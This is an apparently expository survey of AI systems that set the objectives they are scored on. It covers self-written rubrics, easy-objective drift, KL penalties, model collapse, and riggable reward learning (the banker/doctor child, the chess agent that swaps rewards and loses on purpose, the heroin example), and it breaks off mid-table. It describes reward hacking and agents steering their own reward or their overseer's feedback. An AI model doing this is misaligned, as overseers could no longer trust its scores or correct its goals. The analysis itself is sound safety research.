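# Models That Choose the Objective They Then Satisfy

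## What it means for a model to choose the objective it is scored on

Some AI systems set the target they are scored against. A language model may write a list of criteria for a good answer, write the answer, and earn a reward for each criterion the answer meets. Other systems state the score they expect to reach in a game and then try to reach it, or invent the exercises they train on. Researchers build such systems because objectives written by people are expensive, and for many tasks nobody has written any. However, a system that sets its own target could do well by setting a low one. Whether this happens in practice varies from one kind of system to another.

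*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. In nearly all the papers, a fixed outside evaluator judges whether the system has improved. Systems that also rewrite the criteria for improvement are rare, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the safety concern to them.

### A model that writes its own rubric

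*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters to write a rubric, or list of success criteria, before every answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of a rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules include "exactly five distinct artifacts", each from a different culture and period. Its softer principles include engaging language and a consistent format.

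In Yu and colleagues' system, the model reads an instruction, writes a rubric, and then writes an answer with the rubric in view. A separate verifier model marks each criterion as met or not met, and hard rules count twice as much as principles. This score has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward. A "golden" rubric that comes with the dataset accounts for another 0.3. The last 0.2 is for format. The model gets full marks for writing ten criteria and nothing for writing five or fewer, or fifteen or more. Yu and colleagues added this requirement because the model might otherwise write "a minimal set of trivial and easily satisfied criteria" and be rewarded for meeting them.

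Call any system with this structure a self-conditioning loop. It has a *selector*, which picks the objective (here, the model while it writes the rubric), and a *generator*, which acts under that objective (the same model while it writes the answer). A *scorer* measures how well the output met the objective (the verifier). Finally there may be an *update*, which changes the weights of the model in light of the score. In words, one turn of the loop runs:

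task → selector writes an objective → generator acts under it → scorer compares the result with the objective → update → next task

(In diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, "self-conditioning" means something else: in *Analog Bits* (2022) it is the practice of feeding the network its own earlier estimate of the sample.)

The *own-objective score* is the score an output gets on the objective the system chose. An *outside measure* is a score the system neither chose nor computed, such as the result of a held-out test.

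A rubric is only one form the objective can take.

| Form of objective | What the selector produces | What the scorer checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target return | A number: the total reward to aim for | Whether the total came out near that number |
| Goal state | A situation to bring about, such as an object in a certain place | Whether the situation came about |
| Reward weights | How much each of several rewards counts | The weighted total |
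| Rubric | A list of criteria | The share of criteria met |
| Own verdict | A judgment on the system's own answer | Nothing further: the judgment is the score |
| Training task | A problem to solve | A test, a proof checker, or agreement among several attempts |

Reward weights are probably the least familiar entry. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of drones that serve as flying phone masts. Their reward is quality of service minus energy used, collisions and broken safety rules, each multiplied by a weight. Too much weight on service makes the drones waste energy, while too much on energy makes them save their batteries at the expense of service. Normally an engineer picks the weights. If the controller picked them, it could raise its total reward by moving weight onto whatever it already did well.

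### Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Most of these loops use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The system picks actions using its *policy*, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is its reply.

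A *reward* is the number a model receives after an action. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat gets +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, often with later ones counted for less. An action that lowers the next reward can still raise the return. When one of Bista's drones has a low battery, it loses reward by leaving a crowd of users to go and recharge, but it ends the day with a higher return. Language models usually receive a single reward for a whole reply, which makes the reward and the return the same.

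The *policy-gradient update* is the step that turns scores into changed weights. Lambert writes its core as

change in weights ∝ (how good the action was) × (the direction that makes the action more likely).

An attempt usually counts as good if it scores above average. In a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

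To *condition* a model on something is to give it an extra input on which its output can depend. Yu and colleagues' answers are conditioned on a rubric as well as on the task, and the probability of a whole attempt splits accordingly:

π(rubric, answer | task) = π(rubric | task) × π(answer | task, rubric)

Here π is the policy and the bar means "given".

A *KL penalty* keeps a model from moving too far from its starting point during training. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave the penalty out, and Yu and colleagues also omitted it.

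A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant while computing the update. The quantity still affects the result, but the update is not aimed at changing it. Stop-gradients therefore determine which parts of a loop can learn from the score.

### Which parts of the loop learn

Loops with the same diagram can behave very differently depending on what the update reaches.

Sometimes a system chooses an objective only at run time, and no update follows. A finished model might draft a rubric, write ten answers and keep the one that satisfies the rubric best. The rubric can still be poor. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that automatically generated rubrics tend toward generic qualities such as clarity and relevance and say too little about the knowledge a task requires. This bias does not grow from one task to the next as long as nothing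 carries over between them. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a system with frozen weights can still adapt through a revised prompt for the judge, a tuned selection setting, or a trick saved in shared memory. An agent that keeps notes on which rubrics went well is therefore being updated, even if its weights never change.

In other systems only the generator learns. Its score on the self-chosen objective may rise during training, but the selector's standard stays fixed, so the situation is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with a machine-written scorer. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for part of its training. Its agent splits a task into pieces and hands each piece to a copy of itself. The parent agent writes a weighted rubric before the child copy starts, and the rubric is then frozen.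 Another call to the same model later grades the child's work, with no gradient through the grading. Only the child's work receives gradient in these updates, because rewarding the rubric-writing through the task reward would let the rubrics and the work adapt to each other and inflate the scores.

The separation is incomplete because the model uses the same weights to write the rubrics and do the work, so an update aimed at the work can also change the next rubric. Lyu and colleagues report the reverse effect, in which teaching the model to write better rubrics also made it better at solving the subtasks. Still, a reward for high scores would encourage easy rubrics, while there is no particular reason to expect the side effects of training on the work to do so.

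That reward is present when generator and selector learn together from the same score, and this is where one should most expect drift toward easy objectives. Suppose a model attempts the museum task twice and writes the same five artifacts both times. Attempt A has a demanding rubric, with a find site and a date for every object, and the answer scores 0.6. Attempt B has a vague one, on which the answer need only be clear, relevant and polite, and it scores 1.0. The average is 0.8, so A has an advantage of −0.2 and B of +0.2. By the formula above, the direction that makes an attempt more likely is a sum of two terms, one for the rubric and one for the answer:

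∇ log π(rubric, answer | task) = ∇ log π(rubric | task) + ∇ log π(answer | task, rubric)

The advantage multiplies both the rubric term and the answer term, so the update makes vague rubrics more likely even though neither answer was better than the other. Blocking the rubric term would mean that the update trains only the answer.

Yu and colleagues' update has this form, with eight attempts per task. Adding a golden rubric discourages vague rubrics only to the extent that they lead to worse answers. It gives identical answers the same mark, and these marks cancel when the average is subtracted.

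Other forces can outweigh the incentive in this example. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a model which invents training tasks without constraint may drift toward trivial or unsolvable ones. In either case, all attempts at a task score about the same, so the advantages shrink toward zero and the solver stops learning. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) holds that, in closed loops generally, even a model paired with a separate checker will "tend to regress into reward hacking via tacit cooperation" unless some selection signal comes from outside. This seems most plausible when both models keep learning. A frozen checker cannot cooperate, though a model can still exploit its mistakes.

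There is some direct evidence that learning both jobs at once does damage. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes training a code-writing policy and its reward in a single adapter, a small set of added weights. By the fifth round, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0822, about 34 times that of a comparison run. The training pass rate had risen, but scores on HumanEval, a held-out coding test, had fallen. The training text also shrank from 185 to 86 tokens per sequence, which the study links to the short targets of the added objective. This looks more like two jobs interfering with each other than like a selector learning to choose easier objectives.

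Both parts can also be trained with different rewards. When Lyu and colleagues train the rubric writer, they use several attempts at one subtask whose success an outside verifier or judge has checked, and they penalize any rubric that fails to score the successes above the failures by some margin. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives a success 0.9 and a failure 0.3 incurs no penalty, while one that gives both 0.9 incurs the full 0.2. A rubric that is too easy is therefore penalized because it doesn't separate successes from failures. The verified outcomes are an *anchor*, meaning something that ties the selector or scorer to facts the loop cannot change.

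### How this differs from ordinary reward hacking

In the usual account of reward hacking, someone other than the model sets the objective. The designers cannot compute the true reward they care about, so they use a proxy they can compute, such as a model trained on human preferences. Training raises the proxy score, but past some point the score rises only because of the proxy's errors. Lambert's examples are long, confident replies that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens repeated because of a quirk in the reward model. The proxy had these flaws from the start, and training changed the outputs to exploit them.

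In a self-conditioning loop, the score can rise while the output stays the same, even if every criterion is sound and the verifier assesses each one correctly. In the museum example, the score rose although the answer did not change, and the verifier correctly found the answer clear, relevant and polite.

The two failures can occur together, since a model that writes its own rubric may also learn to fool the verifier. One way to tell them apart is to grade new answers against old rubrics. Suppose the own-objective score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 over training. If the new answers still get 0.6 under the old rubrics, the higher score came from the change in rubrics. If they get 0.8, the answers changed in a way the old rubrics reward, and only an outside measure can show whether that was improvement or hacking.

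### Did the model improve, or did the target move?

In every system of this kind, the own-objective score can rise because the model gets better or because the objective gets easier, and the rise alone is not enough to tell which. *Easy-objective drift* occurs when the selector shifts toward objectives on which the current generator already scores high, without a matching gain on an outside measure. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* cites earlier work on self-improving code agents in which reward rose without a corresponding held-out gain in 73.8% of attempts to optimize GPU code and 46.8% of attempts to optimize algorithms.

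Yu and colleagues trained one version of the model with its own rubrics as the only rubric reward. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, its score against those rubrics rose from 58.9 to 69.0. Its average over three outside benchmarks also rose, from 53.2 to 57.2. Another version earned reward only from the golden rubrics and gained nothing by meeting its own, yet its own-rubric score still reached 68.7. Most of the ten-point rise can therefore be explained without assuming that the model made its rubrics easier to meet.

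Training on self-written rubrics alone made the model better at answering but worse at writing rubrics that another model could use. Yu and colleagues gave its rubrics to a second model as a guide for judging answers. The second model's accuracy was 71.7% with rubrics written before training, and it fell to 68.1% with those written after training on self-written rubrics alone. It rose to 74.6% when the first model had been trained on golden rubrics instead.

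They also tried removing the reward for writing roughly ten criteria, which was meant to prevent trivial rubrics. On open-ended tasks, the average rubric shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5, and the outside score fell by 4.5 points. But in the one example they describe, the short rubric was harder to satisfy. Each of its two criteria combined several demands, and satisfaction was 27%, compared with 81% for a rubric with thirteen criteria.

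## When choosing and satisfying an objective drifts toward easy ones

Suppose a system has a finite list of objectives it can set itself. Write z for an objective, q(z) for the probability that the selector picks it, and π(y | z) for the probability that the generator then produces the output y. The *attainability* of an objective, s(z), is the average own-objective score the current generator gets under it. On the museum task, a vague rubric might have an attainability of 0.9 and a demanding one 0.3. The average own-objective score of the whole system is

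Σ q(z) s(z), summed over all z.

To isolate the effect of a moving target, most of the calculations below hold the generator, and with it s(z), fixed.

### Conditioning on a self-chosen objective is neutral by itself

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions briefly and the rest at length. If it first writes "short" or "long" with the same frequencies, and then writes an answer of that form, it meets its stated objective every time and gets a perfect own-objective score. But 70% of its answers are still short, and they are the same short answers it would have given without stating an objective.

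In general, let p be the model's own joint distribution over objectives and outputs. If the selector samples z from p(z) and the generator samples from the exact conditional p(y | z), then

Σ p(z) p(y | z) = p(y), summed over all z.

The right-hand side is the distribution of outputs with no stated objective. The equation is the law of total probability. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves a version for agents that pursue goals, in which averaging an agent's behavior over every goal that fits a coarse description gives its behavior under that description alone.

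Real language models obey the identity only roughly. Under a repeated form of it, the *martingale property*, a model's predictions should stay the same on average as it reads more of its own samples. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this on sequences resembling coin flips. The models mostly kept the property over short runs of their own samples and clearly broke it over long ones. In question answering, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found instead that predictions drifted over the first few self-generated answers and then settled. Neither result shows a drift toward easier objectives in particular, but they do mean that some change in a model's outputs after self-conditioning is normal and is not by itself evidence of a tilt.

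The identity also covers only what the model produces, not how the world responds. A model might learn from records of a player who knew which of two boxes held a prize. In those records, the player's choice reveals where the prize is. If the model picks a box at random and treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it will predict a prize in whichever box it picked and be wrong half the time. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this self-delusion and proposes treating the model's own choices as interventions, which carry information about their consequences but not about hidden causes that came before them. An ambitious target that a model sets for itself could mislead it in the same way.

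### What changes when the selector earns the score

If the selector is rewarded with the own-objective score, it maximizes Σ q(z) s(z), which is linear in q. Moving one percentage point of probability from the objective that scores 0.3 to the one that scores 0.9 adds 0.006, however much has already moved. The maximum therefore puts all the probability on the most attainable objective, or splits it in any way among those that tie. Reward weights vary continuously, but a weighted total is linear in them too, so it has the same kind of extreme solution.

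A common training method approaches this maximum step by step: let the system make many attempts, keep the successful ones, and train the model to imitate them. Say the easy objective starts at 10% and the scores are success rates. Of 100 attempts, 10 have the easy objective and 9 of those succeed, while 90 have the hard one and 27 succeed. The easy objective now accounts for 9 of the 36 successes, or 25%. As a formula, the update is

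q′(z) = q(z) s(z) / Σ q(z) s(z).

| Round | Share of easy objectives | Average own-objective score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.84 |

Each round multiplies the odds of the easy objective by 0.9/0.3 = 3. The score more than doubles in four rounds, although the generator gets no better at either objective.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had already studied this update as a way to choose actions. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, identifies it as the common core of several methods, including fine-tuning a language model on its own best answers. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating it leads to the best option among those that had some probability at the start. With the numbers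 above, their bound guarantees an average score within 0.01 of the maximum after seven rounds. They present this as good news, which it is if the score measures what the designer wants, but when the options are objectives and the score measures how well the system met the one it picked, the same theorem describes easy-objective drift. The condition on starting probabilities still applies, so under the exact update an easy objective that the selector never produces cannot take over.

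The speed of this drift depends on how much the objectives' success rates differ. Russo proves that the relative gain from one round equals the square of the success rates' coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. In the first round above, that is (0.18/0.36)² = 0.25, which matches the 25% rise in the score. In Russo's example, two options succeed at rates of 0.495 and 0.505 and start equally likely, and one round raises the average only from 0.5 to 0.50005. With rates that close, the easier option's share of choices would take 220 rounds to go from 10% to 90%, instead of four.

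Policy-gradient training also drifts toward the easy objective, but at a different speed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this speed for a selector with one adjustable number per option. The log of the ratio between two options' probabilities changes at the rate q(i)a(i) − q(j)a(j), where q is an option's probability and a is its advantage. For the easy and hard objectives, this rate is 0.108 when the model chooses the easy one 10% of the time and 0.3 when it chooses it 50% of the time. A rare easy objective therefore spreads slowly at first, because the model seldom tries it.

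The same equation favors common objectives over rare ones that are equally easy. Suppose two objectives score 0.9 and a third scores 0.3, and the model chooses one of the easy objectives with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.2. The two easy objectives have the same advantage, but the more common one is reinforced twice as strongly. Sinha and colleagues write that this collapse does not depend on unequal rewards. Under their equation, though, collapse requires at least one lower-scoring option, because when all scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. Their remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. This preserves variety, but with just two objectives, scoring 0.9 and 0.3, the model would still end up choosing the easy one 75% of the time.

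Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) measured such a tilt in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. They trained an image-and-text model for five rounds on its own correct answers to math problems. People supplied the problems, so the model did not choose its objectives, but keeping only correct answers changes the mix of training problems in the same way. The original set was balanced across five levels of difficulty. In the self-generated data, the easiest level made up 51.1%, and the hardest was nearly absent. The share of problems that the model always solved grew from round to round.

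Even so, the model's average over three tests rose from 31.2 to 41.0. When Guo and colleagues repeated the scarcer problems until each one the model had solved appeared equally often, the average reached 42.8. The tilt toward easy problems therefore seems to have reduced the gain. A problem may also be missing even though the model could solve it. *DART-Math* (2024) found that a widely used synthetic dataset had lost over half of the hardest problems in its source, although models given enough tries can solve more than 99% of the problems in a comparable test set.

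The analysis so far assumes a fixed generator. If the generator improves on the hard objective, the drift toward easy ones weakens. If its score had risen from 0.3 to 0.8 before the first round, four rounds would have raised the easy share from 10% to only 15%. Training can also widen the gap between easy and hard objectives. In one run described in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accuracy improved at every level of difficulty for the first 250 steps. Over the next 750 steps, it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of the problems and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but a selector rewarded for the generator's accuracy would have been pushed slightly more toward easy problems at the end of the run than at step 250.

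### How much a KL penalty helps

A KL penalty of strength β subtracts β × KL(q ‖ q₀) from the average score, where q₀ is the selector before training. The best selector is then

q\*(z) = q₀(z) exp(s(z)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) takes only a few lines. In the notation used here, the penalized score of any selector q works out to β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q\*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals q\*. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists have long known this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

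With the same scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the best selector looks like this:

| Penalty strength β | Odds of the easy objective multiplied by | Easy share from a 50% start | Easy share from a 10% start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 99.8% | 98% |

The multiplier is exp(0.6/β), which is above 1 for every finite β, so the penalty can make the drift arbitrarily small but cannot reverse it. The penalty also prevents total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option with nonzero probability at the start keeps some at the optimum. The remaining probability can still be very small, such as 0.2%.

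*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the exponential and gives 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty, which would make the multiplier here e⁶⁰⁰. Yet *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning of language models, recommends that same value as the minimum for keeping a model close to its base. If a selector trained under such a weak penalty keeps its hard objectives, it is probably because training stopped long before reaching the optimum.

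Some projects also update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces it with a recent copy of the model in training, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate and learning slows. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the optimum after i such periods is the same as with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/i. At β = 0.5, the easy share would therefore rise from 50% to 77% after one period and 99.8% after five. In that paper's summarization experiments, resets improved results on a separate gold-standard reward model in most setups. But when a selector is scored on the objective it chooses, each reset further weakens the constraint that keeps it close to the original model.

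Repeated selection is closely related to the KL penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes image generators that learn from their own outputs after users pick their favorites. If users pick from very many candidates, t rounds of this training give the same result as one KL-penalized optimization with β = 1/t. The selection update has the same structure, with log s(z) as the reward, so stopping it early acts much like a penalty. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the first paper's convergence result to users whose tastes differ.

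Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in reference data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the reference. In the running example, the original selector chooses easy objectives 10% of the time. If half of each round's training examples come from that selector and half from the current successes, the share of easy objectives rises to about 37% and stays there. Without the mixing, it approaches 100%.

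### Losing objectives by chance

Objectives can disappear even when nothing favors the easy ones. Suppose a selector picks one objective 1% of the time, and each round it trains from scratch on 100 of its own samples. The chance that the objective appears in none of the first 100 samples is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a selector that exactly matches the frequencies in its samples will never pick the objective again.

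Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, treats this as Wright–Fisher drift, a process from population genetics. If a fraction μ of the samples has some feature and each round replaces all of them with M new samples, the expected fraction stays at μ, while its variance after one round is μ(1 − μ)/M. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this process as a random walk whose steps shrink as the number of samples grows.

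Chance alone does not push training toward easy objectives, because each objective's expected share stays the same. Over enough rounds one objective takes over completely, and each objective's probability of doing so equals its starting share. A hard objective that starts at 90% would take over nine times out of ten. Repeating the training with different random seeds may distinguish chance from tilt, because chance will eliminate different objectives in different runs, whereas a tilt will keep eliminating the hard ones.

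However, the two effects add up. If the rare objective also succeeds only 10% of the time and the system learns only from successes, the probability that 100 attempts contain no successful example of it rises from 37% to 90%. An objective can therefore disappear after one round, before selection has gradually made it rarer.

Most of the evidence on such losses comes from work on *model collapse*, the decline of generative models that learn from generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start the process and that recovery is nearly impossible. Other recent work holds that the outcome depends more on how the loop handles its data. As *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarizes the field, rare cases vanish first and quality declines later. Adding new data to the old avoids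 collapse, while training each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data leads to a slow decline. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that the long-run behavior differs in kind if any outside source, however minor, keeps contributing samples. A loop that keeps its old objectives and regularly receives a few new ones from outside should therefore be much safer than one that starts over from its latest batch.

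Filtering can help or hurt. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) finds that selecting samples by narrow, local criteria removes the variety that recursive training needs. Riis finds that text loses all structure beyond the models' short memory when a process republishes whatever the models typically write, but keeps much of that structure indefinitely when the process applies its own quality standard. A selector that sets objectives to match what the generator would have written anyway looks more like the process that republishes typical output.

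### Rewarding difficulty instead

One could reward the selector for choosing hard objectives by setting its reward to 1 − s(z). The selection update then multiplies the easy objective's weight by 0.1 and the hard one's by 0.7, and a single round takes the easy share from 10% to below 2%. But an objective that nobody can meet has s(z) = 0 and so gets the highest possible multiplier, 1. If such an objective starts at 1% and the hard one at 89%, the impossible one overtakes it in the thirteenth round. Impossible objectives are also easy to write, since a rubric only has to require both exactly five artifacts and exactly six.

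A reward of s(z)(1 − s(z)) avoids both extremes, since it is 0.09 for the easy objective, 0.21 for the hard one and zero for the impossible one. Systems that invent their own training tasks often use a reward of roughly this shape. *HS-STaR* (2025) gives some support for aiming at the middle. It trained models on only the easiest, only the hardest, or only the borderline problems from a given set. Models trained on either extreme did clearly worse than those trained on the full set, while models trained on the borderline problems did slightly better.

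### When there is no drift

Any one of three conditions removes the tilt toward easy objectives. The simplest is that the selector does not learn from the own-objective score, for example because a stop-gradient blocks the rubric term. Shared weights make this imperfect. Another way to achieve the same result is to sample several answers under one rubric and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. The advantages then sum to zero, so the rubric gets no net push, however easy it is. In the museum example, the vague rubric gained because its score was averaged with that of a demanding one.

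Making the objectives equally attainable also prevents the drift, because the selector then gains nothing by switching. But they are hard to keep equal. A generator gets more practice on the objectives that come up more often, and if practice makes them easier, a small initial difference will grow. If the scores stay nearly equal, Russo's result implies that the drift is slow.

The remaining condition trains the selector on an outside measure. Replace s(z) in the update with u(z), the average outside score of the outputs produced under z, and the selector converges on the objectives that lead to the best outputs. A mixture of the two scores may not be enough. With Yu and colleagues' weights of 0.5 for the model's own rubric and 0.3 for the golden one, an easier rubric raises the total reward unless the golden score falls by more than five thirds of the gain in the model's own score. If that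 score rises from 0.3 to 0.9, as in the example used here, the golden score would have to fall by more than 1, its entire range. The system must also be unable to influence what the outside measure rewards. Otherwise the process is *riggable*, and the selector can again do well by changing the target.

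## Agents that can steer what they learn to want

A selector can drift toward easy objectives through selection alone, without any planning. An agent that plans could reach them faster. If it learns its reward function from experience, and its actions shape that experience, it can choose actions that lead it to learn a function that is easy to satisfy.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such agents in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while already acting on it. Reward functions written in advance tend to have loopholes, and with online learning a person who watches the agent can correct them as they appear. But the agent can also try to influence that person's feedback.

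### A rule from histories to rewards

A *history* h is the complete record of what an agent did and observed. A reward function R gives each history a number. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as any rule that gives, for each history, the probability of each reward function:

P(R | h)

This definition is very broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. The AI picks whichever is easier to provide, writes that word on the ground, then reads it and takes it as the answer. Few people would call this learning, but it fits the definition because it is a rule that maps histories to reward functions. A language model that writes a rubric and then earns reward for meeting it also fits, since the rubric is part of the history and determines what counts as success.

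The agent picks the policy π that maximizes

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h), summed over histories h and reward functions R.

The policy affects this value by changing both how well the history scores under a given reward function and which reward function the history selects.

An *uninfluenceable* process rules out the second effect. Let μ stand for an environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) satisfies

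P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

In words, facts about the world determine the reward function, and the history only supplies evidence about those facts.

A weaker condition constrains only the average reward function. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, after any partial history, the expected final value of e(h) is the same for all policies. The agent can choose how much to learn, but it cannot shift the expected average in a direction it prefers. This is the martingale property again, applied to reward functions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is false.

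### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 under the banker reward function, and medicine is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

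| Child's belief | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Type of process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

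If the parents agree, the child can discover the answer by asking either of them. If the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child chooses its own goal by choosing which parent to ask, and it gets a reward of 10 by asking the mother.

When all four pairs are equally likely, the child cannot make either goal more likely by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because no rule based only on facts about the world can reproduce what the child learns. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker goal without knowing whether the father would agree. To reproduce that certainty, the rule must assign the banker goal to this world. But a child who asks the father becomes equally certain of the doctor goal, so the rule would have to assign that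 goal to the same world instead.

Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that affects no patient, and an unriggable one is like a treatment whose effects average out to zero. Here the choice of parent changes the child's goal in half of the possible worlds, but the changes cancel out.

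An agent can gain by influencing its reward function even when the effects cancel out on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess match. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward is 1 when black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. After a swap, though, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so its best policy is to swap and then lose on purpose.

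Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds that this set may have to include "impossible" environments. The substitute process can also use strange reward functions. For the child who finds all four pairs of answers equally likely, one version assigns 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function to the world where both parents say banker, and an equal mixture of the two functions to each world where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in either kind of world, and the average of the two assignments is the banker function.

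The substitute also leads to the same behavior as the original, so in the chess case it describes an agent that swaps and loses. An agent can therefore be uninfluenceable in this formal sense and still not do what its designers intended.

### Giving up reward for certain

In the next example, the mother says banker and the father says doctor, as in the riggable case, but asking the mother subtracts 1 from both reward functions.

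| Choice | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function the child ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father would earn the child 1 more reward under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because it compares the reward of 9 it would get as a future banker with the reward of 1 it would get as a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

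They prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if the best policy makes such a sacrifice under some relabeling of the reward functions. A relabeling replaces each reward function with another, replaces an average of functions with the average of their replacements, and leaves the learning rule otherwise unchanged. Subtracting the penalty from both functions is an example.

The proof builds a similar two-by-two case for any riggable process. Riggability means that at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different average reward functions. After relabeling, the function reached through a gives 1 for a and 2 for b, while the function reached through b gives −1 for a and 0 for b. Both functions give b one more point than a. But taking a yields 1 and taking b yields 0, so the best policy takes a. This can't happen in an unriggable process, because both actions would lead to the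 same average function, which would also give b more points.

The theorem implies that no riggable process is safe for every set of rewards one might attach to it, but not that every riggable agent will lose reward. Without the penalty, for example, the child who asks the mother loses none.

Rohin Shah gave a more disturbing example in a comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post on the same problem. An agent can give a person heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward of 5 for giving and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a reward of −1 for giving and 1 for asking. Asking has the higher reward in both cases, but the agent gives the heroin because giving earns it 5 and asking earns it 1. Shah found it odd that the agent knows in advance how its action will change its goal.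 In ordinary learning from evidence, an agent can't expect an observation to move its beliefs in a particular direction, so being able to predict the change is a good sign that the learning process is riggable.

### Three ways to go wrong in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then trained small agents on a version of the parent example. The agent moves on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of its starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Picking up the money is worth 10 under the banker function, picking up the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it keeps an even mixture of the banker and doctor functions.

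The experiment compares this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is always the one the mother would name. Armstrong and colleagues treat her answer as the correct one. Both kinds of agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much reward follows each action in each state.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own score | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
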